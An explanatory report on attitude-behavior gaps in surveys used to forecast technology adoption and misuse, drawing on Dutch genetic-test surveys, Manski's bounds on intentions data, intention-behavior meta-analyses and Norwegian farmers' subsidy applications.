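# Attitude-Behavior Gaps in Survey Forecasts of Technology Adoption and Misuse

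## What people say about a technology and what they do with it

An attitude-behavior gap is the difference between what people say, such as whether they approve of something or plan to do it, and what they do. Social psychologists have studied such gaps since the 1930s. The gaps affect forecasts of technology adoption because, before many people own a product, a survey is often the only evidence about who will use it. They also affect forecasts of misuse. Some AI systems can help a user break into computers or impersonate a real person, and a government or developer that wants to know how many people would use them that way may have little evidence except what people say.

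### Four answers about one genetic test

Some companies sell genetic tests directly to consumers, who order a kit online, post back a sample and get the results without going through a doctor. In *Changes in acceptability, consideration, intention, and uptake of direct‐to‐consumer genetic tests*, Leerschool, Wesselius and colleagues (2024) surveyed 907 Dutch adults in spring 2022 about tests for disease risk. Of the respondents, 19.3% found the tests acceptable, 29.4% would consider taking one, 6.2% intended to take one within a year and 0.9% had taken one.

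Each figure measures something different. Approval is how favorably a person judges a technology or an act, whether or not they mean to use it or do it. Consideration is openness to doing the thing at some unspecified time. Intention is a person's statement that they plan to do a given thing, ideally within a stated period, which here was the next year. Uptake is the share of people offered a technology, or able to get it, who obtain or use it at least once. The same team had run a similar survey in 2017, with these results:

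| | What the respondent said | 2017 (836 people) | 2022 (907 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | It is acceptable for companies to give results directly to consumers, with no professional required | 18.3% | 19.3% |
| Consideration | I would consider a test at some point | 12.6% | 29.4% |
| Intention | I intend to take a test in the next year | 5.5% | 6.2% |
| Uptake | I have already bought a test | 0.2% | 0.9% |

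The 0.9% counted as uptake were eight people who had bought their tests before they filled in the questionnaire, and nobody followed up a year later to see what the 6.2% had done. Leerschool and colleagues point out that 0.9% is about 40% of the 2.3% who "definitely" intended to take a test, which is close to the rate at which people carry out their health intentions in other research. That similarity may well be a coincidence because, as they concede, past purchases cannot show how many people will go on to buy.

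Most Dutch adults who intended in 2017 to take a test within a year had not taken one by 2022. If they all had, at least 5.5% of Dutch adults would have taken a test by then. The 2022 figure was 0.9%, based on a count of eight people, and even with a generous allowance for chance, the true share is unlikely to have been above 2%.

More people would consider a test than approved of one, partly because of how the questions were worded. The approval question was about companies that deliver results without requiring a doctor, geneticist or counselor to be involved, and the questions on consideration and intention left out that condition. A respondent could object to how the companies do business and still want the information. But wording cannot be the whole explanation, because the questions were the same in 2017, when fewer people would consider a test than approved of one. Leerschool and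 colleagues suggest that by 2022 more people wanted a test but did not accept one without a professional involved.

The respondents' comments support that interpretation. Leerschool, Wesselius and colleagues (2025), in *Acceptability, consideration, intention, and uptake of six common types*, analyzed what the same 907 people said about six kinds of test. Of the 519 who explained their view of the tests' acceptability, 76.5% gave negative reasons, mainly that customers need a professional's help with the results, especially for health tests.

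| Kind of test | Found it acceptable | Would consider it | Had bought it (people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestry | 50.6% | 21.1% | 22 |
| Entertainment | 49.8% | 16.6% | 6 |
| Sport | 39.1% | 8.5% | 3 |
| Diet and metabolism | 29.7% | 23.9% | 8 |
| Response to medicines | 22.8% | 26.8% | 3 |
| Disease | 19.3% | 29.4% | 8 |

The three health-related kinds drew the least approval and the most consideration. Neither column would have led a forecaster to the purchases. Disease tests came first for consideration, yet nearly three times as many people had bought an ancestry test. Entertainment tests won almost exactly as much approval as ancestry tests, and six people had bought one. (Someone who already owns an ancestry report has little reason to consider another, but with 22 buyers that can have lowered the ancestry figure by two or three points at most.)

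The share of respondents who called disease tests totally unacceptable also rose, from 27.4% in 2017 to 35.8% in 2022, while the share who would consider a test more than doubled. The neutral group shrank from 25.2% to 16.3%. Leerschool and colleagues take this as a sign that people form opinions, for and against, as a new product becomes familiar. That explanation fits poorly with their finding that the share who had heard of disease tests fell from 28.5% to 19.7%, although a change in the question may account for some of the drop. The 2022 sample also contained more graduates, who approved less of the tests and were less willing to consider one. This could explain part of the rise in rejection, but not the rise in consideration.

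Four in five respondents to the 2022 survey had not heard of disease tests before taking it. The researchers introduced the subject with text, videos and webpages, some made by the companies that sell the tests. Many of the answers must have been first impressions, which people can hold sincerely without ever acting on them.

### How many will act, and who

A forecaster may want to know how many people will act, or which people. Level error is the difference between the share of people a survey suggests will act and the share who do. Ranking is how well a survey separates people more likely to act from people less likely to. A survey can rank people perfectly and still have a large level error, or have no level error and rank people no better than chance.

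Suppose a researcher asks 1,000 people in each of two towns whether they will use a new payment app in the next year. In both towns, 300 say yes and 700 say no. A year later, 60 people in the first town have used the app, 54 who said yes and 6 who said no. A forecast of 30% was five times too high, but the answers were still a very good guide to who would use the app, since 18% of those who said yes used it, against less than 1% of those who said no. In the second town, 300 people have used the app, so the 30% forecast was correct. But 90 of them had said yes and 210 had said no, which is 30% of each group, so the answers didn't help predict who would use it.

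Errors in the level of adoption matter to a company ordering stock, while errors in ranking people by likelihood of adoption matter to a company choosing whom to send a voucher. Level errors are often easier to correct. If user counts for similar earlier products show about one user for every five people who said yes, forecasters can divide the number of yeses by five. Dividing doesn't help in the second town, where a person's answer carries no information about what that person will do.

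### From LaPiere to the matching principle

The best-known early study of the gap, published in 1934, found a very large level error. In the early 1930s, when prejudice against Asians was common in the United States, the sociologist Richard LaPiere toured the country with a Chinese couple. He expected hotels and restaurants to turn them away often, but only one of 251 did. Six months later he wrote to all of them to ask whether they would accept Chinese guests. Of the 128 that replied, 118 (92%) said they would not, compared with an actual refusal rate of less than 0.5%. Because only one establishment had refused, the study could not test ranking, meaning whether those that said they would refuse were more likely to do so.

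Later writers often cited LaPiere as proof that attitudes do not govern behavior. Dockery and Bedeian (1989), in *Attitudes versus actions*, call this a misreading. They argue that LaPiere saw a true attitude as a tendency to act in a certain way, and that the discrepancy was between that tendency and what a questionnaire picks up. LaPiere's own words support them. Sechrest (2010), in *Not all attitudes are created equal*, quotes a passage in which LaPiere criticized the questionnaire and described social attitudes as seldom more than "a verbal response to a symbolic situation".

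Allan Wicker's 1969 review did more damage to the idea that attitudes predict behavior, because it concerned whether people with more favorable attitudes were more likely to act on them. Wicker collected 42 studies that had measured both attitudes and behavior, and found that the correlation between them was generally about .15 and rarely above .30. A correlation of 0 means that people's attitudes are no guide to their behavior, and 1 means a perfect match. Wicker concluded that attitudes were much more likely to be unrelated or only slightly related to actions than closely related. Research connecting attitudes and behavior fell out of favor during the 1970s.

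A low correlation can, however, understate how well people's answers separate users from non-users. In the first invented town, the answers separated the two groups very well, yet the correlation between answer and use is only .33. Because five times as many people said yes as used the app, the correlation could not have exceeded .39 even if every user had said yes.

Ajzen and Fishbein (1977) gave the reply that shaped later survey practice. In *Attitude-Behavior Relations*, they argued that researchers had been asking about one thing and observing another. Any act involves an action, a target, a setting and a time. An attitude has the same elements, though some are often left vague. In their review, attitudes and behavior were strongly related only where the question and the act corresponded closely, at least in action and target. This is usually called the principle of compatibility, or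 matching. *Construct-irrelevant item attributes* gives the textbook example that "I intend to register as an organ donor this year" predicts registration far better than "I support organ donation". Two studies made almost exactly this comparison, measuring attitudes both to organ donation in general and to registering as a donor, and giving respondents the chance to register. The specific attitudes explained at least 70% more of the variation in who registered.

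LaPiere's letter fails the matching test badly. It concerned "members of the Chinese race" in general, while the hotel clerks had faced a particular couple at the desk, with an American companion. The person who answered the letter also may not have been the person who had let them in.

The Dutch questions can be compared in the same way. The approval question was about what companies may do, not about an act of the respondent's. The consideration question was about the respondent's own act but set no date. The intention question specified the act, the product and the year, leaving out only the setting, such as the price and the seller, and it produced a much lower figure than the consideration question, 6.2% against 29.4%. Matching does not eliminate errors in level, though. The intention question was just as specific in 2017, yet the share of people who had bought a test five years later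 was about a sixth of the share who had said they would. The evidence for matching consists of correlations, which measure ranking rather than level.

The evidence for matching the specificity of attitude questions to the behavior being predicted is good but incomplete. Kraus (1995), in *Attitudes and the prediction of behavior*, combined 88 studies and found higher correlations where the attitude and the behavior were equally specific. For the theory of planned behavior, Ajzen's later model in which attitudes work mainly through intentions, the support comes from individual studies, and *Progress on theory of planned behavior research* lists matching among the influences not yet tested by pooling studies. General questions are also useful. In *Do Attitudes Predict Behavior?*, Sauro explains Ajzen's view that a general attitude to a shop is a poor guide to whether one customer will buy something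 this week, but that over many customers and a longer time the satisfied ones do tend to buy more.

### Why misuse is harder to forecast than purchase

Harmful acts are rare, which makes them hard to measure in a survey. Only eight of the 907 Dutch respondents had bought a disease test, too few for the researchers to establish that uptake had grown since 2017. A survey of the same size about an act that one adult in 10,000 commits would usually reach nobody who had done it. A few false positives, from respondents who misread the question or answered as a joke, could easily outnumber the people who meant what they said.

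Offenders also hide what they do, so there may be no full count of misuse, only the cases that came to light. With genetic tests, a researcher can calculate the level error by comparing the survey figure with the number a company has sold. The method of dividing by five depends on an earlier count of what people actually did.

Shame also distorts survey answers about misuse. People who overstated their interest in a genetic test had little reason to lie, and the error ran in one direction. With misuse, shame pushes the number who admit willingness below the true figure, while careless and joking answers push it above, and a forecaster cannot tell beforehand which effect will be larger. A correction based on sales could therefore make a forecast of misuse less accurate. LaPiere's study of hotels and restaurants shows that people do not always understate the harm they would do. In 1930s America,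 a business risked little by writing that it refused Chinese guests, and nearly all the businesses that wrote this had accepted them.

In 1937 Stephen Corey compared people's attitudes to cheating, measured on a highly reliable scale, with an objective measure of their cheating, and found a correlation of only .02. Ajzen and Fishbein would have expected a weak correlation, because the scale measured attitudes to cheating in general. But researchers studying misuse often have to settle for general questions, since few people will answer a precise one about a crime they plan to commit.

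Obstacles further weaken the link between attitudes and behavior. *Which behaviors do attitudes predict?*, a meta-analysis of 1,001 results, reports an average correlation of .41 between the two when social pressure to act and the difficulty of the act were both average. The correlation fell to .30 when both were one standard deviation higher. The finding about social pressure applies to misuse only by analogy, because the analysis measured pressure to do something, whereas most people are under pressure not to commit crimes. The finding about difficulty applies more directly. A person may want to break into someone's computer but have no idea how, and on this evidence, a tool that made it easy would bring such people's behavior closer to their wishes.

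## How well an honest answer can predict behavior

Careless and dishonest answers explain only part of the gap. Someone who answers a survey question carefully and truthfully still does not know whether they will lose their job next month or whether a better product will come out. In *The Use of Intentions Data to Predict Behavior* (1989; journal version 1990), the economist Charles Manski worked out how much a forecaster could learn from a yes-or-no answer if every respondent were honest and as well informed as possible. Because real respondents are neither, his analysis sets an upper limit on what to expect from real surveys.

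### Manski's bounds

Manski divides the causes of a person's behavior into what the person knows when surveyed, such as their income and tastes, and what happens afterwards, such as a price rise or a new job. Given what they know, each person has some probability of acting. Manski assumes that people know this probability, which economists call having rational expectations, and that they answer yes if it is at least 50% and no if it is lower.

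Everyone who said yes then has at least a 50% chance of acting, so in a large group at least half of them will act. Everyone who said no has at most a 50% chance, so at most half of them will. If 60% of a population says yes and 40% says no, the lowest possible uptake is 30%, which happens when half of those who said yes act and nobody else does. The highest is 80%, which happens when everyone who said yes acts, along with half of those who said no.

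In general, if a share *q* says yes, uptake must lie between *q*/2 and *q*/2 + 1/2.

| Share saying yes | Lowest possible uptake | Highest possible uptake |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 20% | 10% | 60% |
| 60% | 30% | 80% |
| 100% | 50% | 100% |

The range is always 50 percentage points wide. A bigger sample does not narrow it, because the uncertainty comes from making people report a probability as "yes" or "no." Splitting the sample by age or sex doesn't help either, since each subgroup has its own 50-point range.

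In one of Manski's examples, everyone in a population has a 51% chance of acting, so everyone says yes and 51% act, without anyone having made a mistake. Forecasters have often assumed that such a shortfall needs explaining. The demographers Charles Westoff and Norman Ryder found that 40.5% of the women in a 1970 US survey intended to have more children and 34.0% had done so five years later, which they called a substantial overshoot. But when 40.5% say yes, honest and accurate answers are consistent with anywhere from about 20% to 70% of the women having more children.

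The bounds are least helpful for rare acts. If each of 1,000 people has a 3% chance of doing something, all 1,000 will honestly say no, and about 30 will do it. There can therefore be a good deal of misuse of a tool even when everyone surveyed sincerely says they don't plan to misuse it.

### When uptake falls outside the bounds

If 60% say yes and 15% act, Manski's assumptions cannot all be true. Respondents may have overestimated their chances of acting, or said "yes" when they meant "maybe." Or one event may have changed everyone's behavior at once, such as a government ban on an app that most people were going to use. Manski calls this an aggregate shock, and the bounds hold only if none occurs.

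The numbers alone don't show which of these explanations is right. If people say yes whenever their chance of adopting is at least 20%, the lowest expected uptake is 12% (a fifth of the 60% who said yes), and an uptake of 15% is no longer surprising. Low uptake also doesn't prove that people lied or that their answers were worthless. In the first of the two invented towns, uptake of the payment app was far below its 15% floor, yet the answers identified nearly all the users. In the second town, uptake matched the forecast, but fewer than half of those who said yes had used the app, which could not happen if their answers were honest and accurate. A forecaster can detect that failure only by following the same people.

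Manski made this check with a US study of people who had left high school in 1972. In fall 1973 it asked them what they expected to be doing in October 1974, and a year later it asked what they were doing. The men's answers came out as follows:

| Activity | Of those who expected to do it, share who did | Of those who did not expect to, share who did |
|---|---|---|
| Paid work | 80% | 42% |
| Academic courses | 67% | 6% |
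| Military service | 67% | 1% |
| Vocational courses | 16% | 3% |
| Homemaking | 9% | 0.4% |

The answers about work, academic courses and the military fit the bounds. Those about vocational courses and homemaking fall far outside them, and the samples were too large for chance to be a likely explanation. Manski could see no obvious shock that would have kept so many people out of vocational courses, and refused to make one up after the fact. Even so, men who expected to take such courses were about five times as likely as other men to do so. The 1970 survey of women had a similar failure. In that survey, 41% of women who intended to have their next child within two years did so, compared with 29% of those who intended to wait. The Dutch answers about genetic tests also fall outside the bounds, since uptake five years later was well below half the share who had intended to buy one within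 a year.

### Why correlations mislead for rare acts

As the first town showed, the correlation between answers and acts cannot reach 1 when more people say yes than act. For rare acts, the highest possible correlation is very low. Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 people say they would do something and 10 do it. Even if all 10 had said yes, the correlation is only .20.

When more people say yes than act, the highest possible correlation is

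√[ *a*(1 − *q*) / *q*(1 − *a*) ]

where *q* is the share who say yes and *a* is the share who act. With *q* at .20 and *a* at .01, this is the square root of .008/.198, or about .20. If one person in 1,000 acts, the ceiling drops to .06. Replacing yes and no with a finer scale of willingness raises the ceiling only a little. If willingness follows a bell curve and the 1% who act are exactly the most willing 1%, the correlation is still only about .27.

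The same correlation can therefore describe very different surveys. Here are two invented ones, each of 1,000 people:

| | Common act | Rare act |
|---|---|---|
| Said yes | 500 | 200 |
| Acted | 500 | 10 |
| Acted after saying yes | 300 | 10 |
| Acted after saying no | 200 | 0 |
| Correlation | .20 | .20 |

The survey missed 40% of the people who did the common act but none of those who did the rare one. A researcher who reported only that answers "explained 4% of the variance" in the rare act would have hidden the fact that the survey missed no one. It is more useful to report what share of each group acted, which for the rare act is 5% of those who said yes and none of those who said no. The survey is still of limited use for predicting misuse, because it cuts the list of suspects from 1,000 to 200, but 19 out of 20 people on the shorter list will do nothing.

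A low maximum possible correlation does not explain every weak result. In the survey about the rare act, a correlation of .05 would mean that 4 of the 10 people who acted had said yes, compared with the 2 expected by chance.

The problem is milder for common behaviors. The simulations in *How we are misinterpreting physical activity intention* held the correlation between intending to exercise and exercising at .49 and changed only how the answers were distributed. When intention and activity both followed a bell curve, 16% of the simulated people had high intentions and low activity. When the distributions resembled those in real exercise surveys, where many people intend to exercise and fewer do, that share was 30%.

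### From belief to intention to use

Manski's analysis does not explain where a respondent's probability of acting comes from. Psychologists have tried to explain it with models in which beliefs cause intentions and intentions cause behavior. The best known is the theory of planned behavior (Ajzen, 1991), which starts from three kinds of belief. Beliefs about what an act will lead to produce an attitude toward it. Beliefs about what other people expect produce a sense of social pressure, called the subjective norm. Beliefs about obstacles and opportunities produce perceived behavioral control, which is how easy or hard the person thinks the act would be. The attitude, norm and perceived control together shape an intention, which for Ajzen indicates how hard the person is willing to try. The intention leads to the act if the person has actual control, meaning the time, money, skills and help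 from others that the act requires.

Bosnjak, Ajzen and Schmidt (2020), in *The Theory of Planned Behavior*, add that perceived control affects how strongly attitude and social pressure shape a person's intention. Someone who likes the idea of a payment app but believes they could never set it up will not form a strong intention to use it. Researchers also use perceived control as a stand-in for actual control, which they can rarely measure. This works only if people judge their abilities accurately, and people who have never tried a technology often have little basis for judging.

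Fred Davis's 1985 MIT doctoral thesis, *A Technology Acceptance Model for Empirically Testing New End-User Information Systems*, proposed a simpler chain for computer systems. In the technology acceptance model, people's beliefs about how useful and how easy to use a system would be shape their attitude toward it, which shapes their intention to use it, which leads to use. Ease of use may work partly by making a system more useful, because a person gets more done with a tool that takes less effort. *User Acceptance of Computer Technology* (Davis, Bagozzi and Warshaw, 1989) tested these ideas on a group of users over 14 weeks. By the end, perceived usefulness explained more than half of the variation in intentions. Ease of use had a small effect that faded, and social pressure had none. The two beliefs affected intentions only partly through attitudes, so a person may intend to use a system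 they don't much like because it gets the job done.

*Predicting User Intentions* compared the two models and found that both predicted intentions quite well. The acceptance model did slightly better and was easier to apply, while the theory of planned behavior gave more specific information about what users thought. But the outcome measured was intention, so the comparison doesn't show how well either model predicts whether people go on to use a system.

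Many failures happen at that last step. A person may intend to use an app that does not run on their phone, costs more than they can afford or is too hard for them to use. Access, cost and skill belong to what Ajzen calls actual control, so the theory of planned behavior allows for such failures. The acceptance model has no separate variable for price, perhaps because it grew out of research on office software, which the employer usually buys. Habit can also interfere, as when someone who intends to pay by phone uses a card because they always have. Bosnjak and colleagues describe a study of energy saving at work in which adding habit to the theory of planned behavior improved its predictions of what employees reported doing a month later.

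Other failures start earlier in the chain, with beliefs that change or become outdated after the survey. A news story about a data leak can change a person's attitude to an app, and Conner (2021) points out in *Attitude stability as a moderator* that an attitude that does not last until the moment of action is unlikely to predict it. Similarly, if the company adds a fee or drops a feature after the survey, respondents' beliefs about usefulness describe an earlier version of the product. This is a particular risk for surveys about products that are not yet on sale.

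An obstacle's effect on a forecast depends on whom it stops. A fee that deters buyers more or less at random lowers uptake but leaves the ranking mostly intact. A required skill that only some people have changes who acts. A tool that supplies the skill could also create intentions that an earlier survey could not have found, because perceived control affects intention. Fear of the consequences is another obstacle. *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment* predicts from the theory that intentions match behavior less closely where personal risk is high, as it is for most crimes.

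Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, objects to Ajzen and Fishbein's account of intentions. They define a behavioral intention as a person's subjective probability of acting, but also say that intentions should always predict behavior if they are measured properly and do not change. Both statements can be true only if the probability is always 0 or 1. Someone who puts their chance of buying an app at 70% may not buy it, even without changing their mind or meeting an unusual obstacle, because three in ten such people will not buy.

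### Asking for a probability

Manski's remedy is to ask people how likely they are to act. Psychologists call this estimate, which takes obstacles into account, a behavioral expectation. Averaging the estimates gives a forecast of uptake. If each of 1,000 people has a 51% chance of acting and each of another 1,000 has a 99% chance, everyone in both groups would answer yes to a yes/no question, but the groups' average probabilities are 51% and 99%. If everyone has a 3% chance, everyone says no, but the average probability is 3%. If people answer honestly and accurately, averaging their probabilities removes the 50-point range that yes/no answers leave.

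In *Consumer Buying Intentions and Purchase Probability* (1966), the economist Thomas Juster argued that buying surveys might have a poor record mainly because of how their questions were worded, and he devised a scale of purchase probabilities to replace those questions. Adding "uncertain" to "yes" and "no" helps much less, because one person may use it for any probability between 40% and 60%, and another for anything between 5% and 95%.

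An honest answer about what someone *would* do may also not be a prediction of what they will do. Manski distinguishes between asking voters whom they expect to vote for and asking whom they would vote for if the election were today. Suppose a candidate is about to have a medical examination and will probably turn out to be healthy. A voter who mildly prefers this candidate if healthy, but would strongly oppose a sick one, could honestly predict voting for the candidate. If the election were today, the same voter might choose the opponent to be safe. Surveys that describe an imaginary situation have a related weakness, because they usually leave out facts that people would know when making the real choice. Respondents can allow for these missing facts if they can answer with a probability, such as 30%.

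When Manski began asking survey respondents for probabilities in the early 1990s, they answered as readily as they answered questions about attitudes, and they used the whole scale, usually rounding to the nearest 5. Many survey researchers had believed that ordinary people could not state probabilities, and skeptics had predicted that respondents would refuse or would answer only 0, 50 or 100. Most people prefer to express their own beliefs in words, but in one experiment virtually all were willing to use numbers if the situation called for it. Words have a worse drawback, because "fairly likely" means different things to different people.

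Poor understanding is a more serious objection to asking people for probabilities than refusal is. *Eliciting Survival Expectations of the Elderly in Low-Income Countries* reports a test in which older people in India picked a number of beans to show how likely something was. About 87% answered a question about their own survival. But 21% gave a higher chance of going to the market within two days than within two weeks, even though the two weeks include the two days. Researchers can at least detect this error by comparing the two answers, a check that yes-or-no answers don't provide.

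Even people who understand probabilities can estimate them badly. Manski reports that in a 1994 US survey, workers gave themselves on average about a 15% chance of having no health insurance a year later, very close to the share who were uninsured in 1995. They also put their chance of being burgled at about 16%, when the true rate was 3% to 5%. In another survey, teenagers aged 15 and 16 gave themselves on average a 20% chance of dying before they were 20, when the real figure was 0.4%. *Subjective Probabilities in Household Surveys* (Hurd 2009) reports that stated probabilities predict well where people have private information, as they do about their own health and retirement. Stated probabilities should therefore also predict people's purchases well, and their crimes too if they are willing to admit to them.

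For rare acts, however, a few bad answers can make the average far too high. If 1 respondent in 20 says 50% without thinking and everyone else gives an accurate answer close to zero, the forecast will be at least 2.5%, even if the true rate is one in 10,000. Manski suggests letting people give a range of probabilities when they are unsure, and *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations* develops a way to treat rounded answers as ranges. Either method would show how vague such an answer was, but not whether the person meant it.

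## Studies that follow the same people from answer to action

Manski could check the 1972 school leavers' answers because researchers went back to the same people a year later. A prospective study records what people say and what they later do, so it can measure both level error and ranking. Psychologists have run hundreds of these studies, mostly on health.

### How closely behavior follows intention

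The most widely quoted figure is an average correlation of .53 between intention and later behavior. It comes from the psychologist Paschal Sheeran, who in 2002 pooled ten earlier meta-analyses covering 422 studies (Sheeran and Webb, *The Intention–Behavior Gap*, 2016). Health psychologists such as McDermott (2016) square the correlation and say that intention explains 28% of the variance in behavior. If researchers predicted how much each person in a group would exercise from that person's intention, their total squared error would be 28% lower than if they predicted the group average for everyone.

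Intention is a fairly good guide to behavior. If half of a group intends to do something and half does it, a correlation of .53 between intention and behavior means that about three in four of those who intended to act did so, against about one in four of the rest. Attitudes are a weaker guide. Their average correlation with behavior in the 88 studies Kraus reviewed was .38, or 14% of the variance. In a group split the same way, 69% of those with a favorable attitude would act, against 31% of the rest.

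Other reviews put the figure for intention lower. Conner and Norman (2022), in *Understanding the intention-behavior gap*, cite estimates of 18% to 23% of the variance, and the US National Cancer Institute gives 20% to 30% for health behaviors. Even these may be too high, because many of the studies relied on people's own reports of their behavior. Conner and Norman report that intention and perceived control together explained 31% of the variance in self-reported behavior, but only 20% in objectively measured behavior. For exercise, the figures were 26% and 12%.

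If a person tells a researcher in March that they will exercise often, they have some reason to remember exercising often when the researcher returns in June. People who are generally optimistic about themselves may also give high answers both times. Either tendency creates a correlation between the two answers, whatever the person did in between.

A correlation between intentions and behavior does not show that intentions cause behavior. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006) found that when experimenters strengthened people's intentions, their behavior changed only about half as much.

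### People who meant to act and did not

The gap between intention and behavior comes from people who intended to act and did not, and people who did not intend to act but did. Sheeran and Webb call the first group "inclined abstainers" and attribute most of the gap to them. The clearest numbers come from studies of exercise. In *How big is the physical activity intention-behaviour gap?*, Rhodes and de Bruijn (2013) combined ten studies totaling 3,899 people and compared their intentions with whether they later met public health guidelines for physical activity.

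| | Was active | Was not active |
|---|---|---|
| Intended to be | 42% | 36% |
| Did not intend to be | 2% | 21% |

Of the sample, 78% intended to be active, including 36% who did not follow through, so 46% of intenders failed. (The paper's abstract also gives the gap as 48%, but 36 out of 78 is 46%.) Only 2% of the sample became active without intending to.

Part of this imbalance is arithmetic. The share who intended to act but didn't, minus the share who acted without intending to (36% − 2%), always equals the share who intended to act minus the share who did (78% − 44%). So whenever more people intend to do something than do it, inclined abstainers must outnumber people who act without intending to. Comparing activity rates by intention is more informative. About 54% of those who intended to be active were, compared with about 9% of those who did not intend to be, so the answers distinguished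 well between people who were more and less likely to be active.

Both percentages also fall within Manski's bounds, so a 46% failure rate does not prove that people's willpower collapsed or that they misjudged themselves.

The pattern may reverse for rare acts, because far more people say no than yes. Suppose 20 people in 1,000 intend to do something and half of them do it, while 2% of the other 980 do it without having planned to. Then about 10 of the people who acted had said yes, and about 20 had truthfully said no. A forecaster who relied on the yes answers would miss two-thirds of the people who acted, which is a bigger problem than the 10 inclined abstainers.

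People sometimes fail to act on their intentions for mundane reasons. Sheeran and Webb describe an experiment in which 8% of young, healthy participants forgot to do what they intended after a delay of five seconds, and 24% forgot when they had to divide their attention. People also miss brief opportunities, put off unpleasant tasks, and skip necessary first steps. Someone who firmly intends to use a condom, for example, may not have bought one. For a new technology, these steps might be creating an account or finding a compatible phone.

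Some people don't do what they said they would because they change their minds. Conner and Norman report that, across seven studies of exercise, the correlation between intention and behavior was .60 among people whose intentions stayed the same between two surveys and .27 among people whose intentions shifted. Sheeran and Webb consider stability the best sign that someone will carry out an intention, better than how certain the person claims to be. They argue that several other factors, such as expecting to regret not acting, help largely by making intentions more stable.

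A forecaster could survey the same people twice and give more weight to those whose answers did not change. But a second survey takes time and money, and few people may have settled intentions about a product as unfamiliar as genetic tests were to the Dutch respondents.

### Reported use and logged use

Researchers who study why people accept new software have often measured intention to use it without measuring use. Wu (2009), in *Intention or Behavior, on Which Should Researchers Concentrate?*, tested whether this was sound with a meta-analysis of research on the technology acceptance model. Perceived usefulness and ease of use were more likely to predict the intention to use a system than actual use, and Wu concluded that intention could not stand in for use. A survey can therefore explain very well why people say they will adopt a system but do much worse at explaining who adopts it.

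Turner, Kitchenham and colleagues (2010), in *Does the Technology Acceptance Model predict Actual Use?*, reviewed 79 studies that measured use in some way. They found that intention was likely to be correlated with use, while usefulness and ease of use were less likely to be. They counted how many studies found each link, which shows how consistently a link appears but not how strong it is.

In 2012, Wu and Du separated three measures of use that researchers often treat as interchangeable. Actual usage is what the system records. Reported usage is how much users say they use the system, such as hours a week. Assessed usage is users' own rating of how much they use it, typically on the same sort of scale that measures intention. Intention correlated most strongly with assessed usage and least strongly with actual usage, so it seemed to predict use better when the measure of use was more like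 another survey answer.

A low correlation with logs does not always mean that people answered falsely. A log may miss someone who uses the same service on another device or through a colleague's account, and a few very heavy users can dominate the totals. But adoption forecasts are about use, so the correlation with logged use is closer to what a forecaster needs. *Rethinking the Intention to Behavior Link in Information Technology Use*, another meta-analysis, attributes the mixed results in this field partly to differences in research design, including whether people had a choice about using the system.

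Bhattacherjee and Sanford, in *The intention–behaviour gap in technology usage*, ask whether some people's intentions predict behavior better than others' do. They distinguish strong attitudes from weak ones. Two people may give a product the same high score, one after thinking it over and the other because a friend liked it. In an experiment they cite, people who enjoy thinking hard and people who don't were equally favorable to an answering machine after seeing an advertisement for it. Two days later, the first group still liked it as much, but the second group liked it less.

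Bhattacherjee and Sanford studied 81 employees of the city hall in L'viv, Ukraine. The city hall had installed a system for tracking permits and complaints, but almost nobody used it. Many of the staff had never used a computer. After three days of training, the employees rated their intention to use the system, its relevance to their jobs, and their skill with email, word processing and computers in general. Three months later they reported how much they were using it.

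Intention alone explained 33% of the variance in use. It predicted use better for employees with more computer skills. The researchers expected the same for employees who found the system relevant to their work, but the evidence for that was weak. Relevance instead predicted use directly, about as well as intention did. Adding skill and relevance to the model raised the variance explained to 73%, though a model with that many terms can fit a sample of 81 people partly by chance. City hall kept no logs, so employees reported their own use, which probably inflated all these figures, judging by Wu and Du's findings.

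### Norwegian farmers and the subsidy records

Norway pays farmers a subsidy to grow cover crops, which are planted alongside or after the main crop to protect the soil. Byfuglien, van Valkengoed and Innocenti (2025), in *Good intentions, limited action*, surveyed 513 horticultural farmers between February and April 2023 and asked how likely they were to apply for the subsidy that year. In November the researchers obtained the government's records of who had applied, instead of asking the farmers. The subsidy covers the cost for most farmers, so few who planted cover crops would have had reason not to claim it.

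Respondents answered on a seven-point scale, and the researchers counted anyone above the midpoint as intending to apply. By that definition, 49% intended to apply and 16% did.

| | Applied | Did not apply | Share who applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended to apply | 46 | 150 | 23% |
| Did not intend to apply | 16 | 187 | 8% |

Byfuglien and colleagues write that about one in three intending farmers followed through, but their counts show that fewer than one in four did. The higher figure seems to come from dividing the 16% who applied by the 49% who had intended to. That calculation counts every applicant as having intended to apply, but a quarter of them had not.

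The share of farmers who said they would apply was therefore about three times the share who did, and uptake was below the minimum of roughly 25% that Manski's bounds set when 49% say yes. The answers were better at ranking farmers than at predicting the level of uptake, since those who intended to apply were about three times as likely to do so as the others. The seven-point answers had a correlation of .27 with applications and explained 7% of the variance, far less than Sheeran's 28%. But because many more farmers intended to apply than did, a yes-or-no version of the answers could not have correlated with applications above about .44.

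Almost all the predictive value was in the top answer. Farmers who chose 2 ("very low") were about as likely to apply as those who chose 5 ("somewhat"), and only those who chose 7 ("very high") stood out. The researchers' cutoff grouped mildly inclined farmers with those who had made up their minds, which explains some of the level error.

Intentions and applications also had different predictors. Farmers were more likely to intend to apply if they knew more about cover crops, felt a need to adapt to the climate, were willing to take risks or relied on advisers, but none of these factors clearly predicted applying once the researchers controlled for the others and for intention. Farmers who had grown cover crops before had about 2.6 times the odds of applying, even compared with others who had stated the same intention. Byfuglien and colleagues suggest that experience gives farmers the confidence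 to follow through, though many of these farmers may also have been continuing what they already did. Forecasters cannot use past use as a predictor for a product nobody has used yet.

The respondents were not typical either. Among all Norwegian farmers, 7% applied, less than half the rate among respondents. Some farmers could not have grown cover crops, for instance because they only kept animals. But the invitation said the survey was about cover crops, so it probably attracted farmers who were already interested. Applying the 49% figure to the whole country would have overestimated applications by a factor of seven, partly because fewer respondents applied than said they would, and partly because respondents were more likely to apply than other farmers.

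### Turning purchase intentions into sales forecasts

Companies have dealt with level error for decades, usually by discounting each survey answer at a different rate. A typical survey describes a product and offers five answers, from "definitely would buy" to "definitely would not buy". The forecaster then looks up what share of the people who gave each answer about earlier products went on to buy them. For example, ACNielsen's BASES model assumes that 75% of people who answer "definitely would buy" will do so, according to Pierre Chandon, Vicki Morwitz and Werner Reinartz in MarketingProfs.

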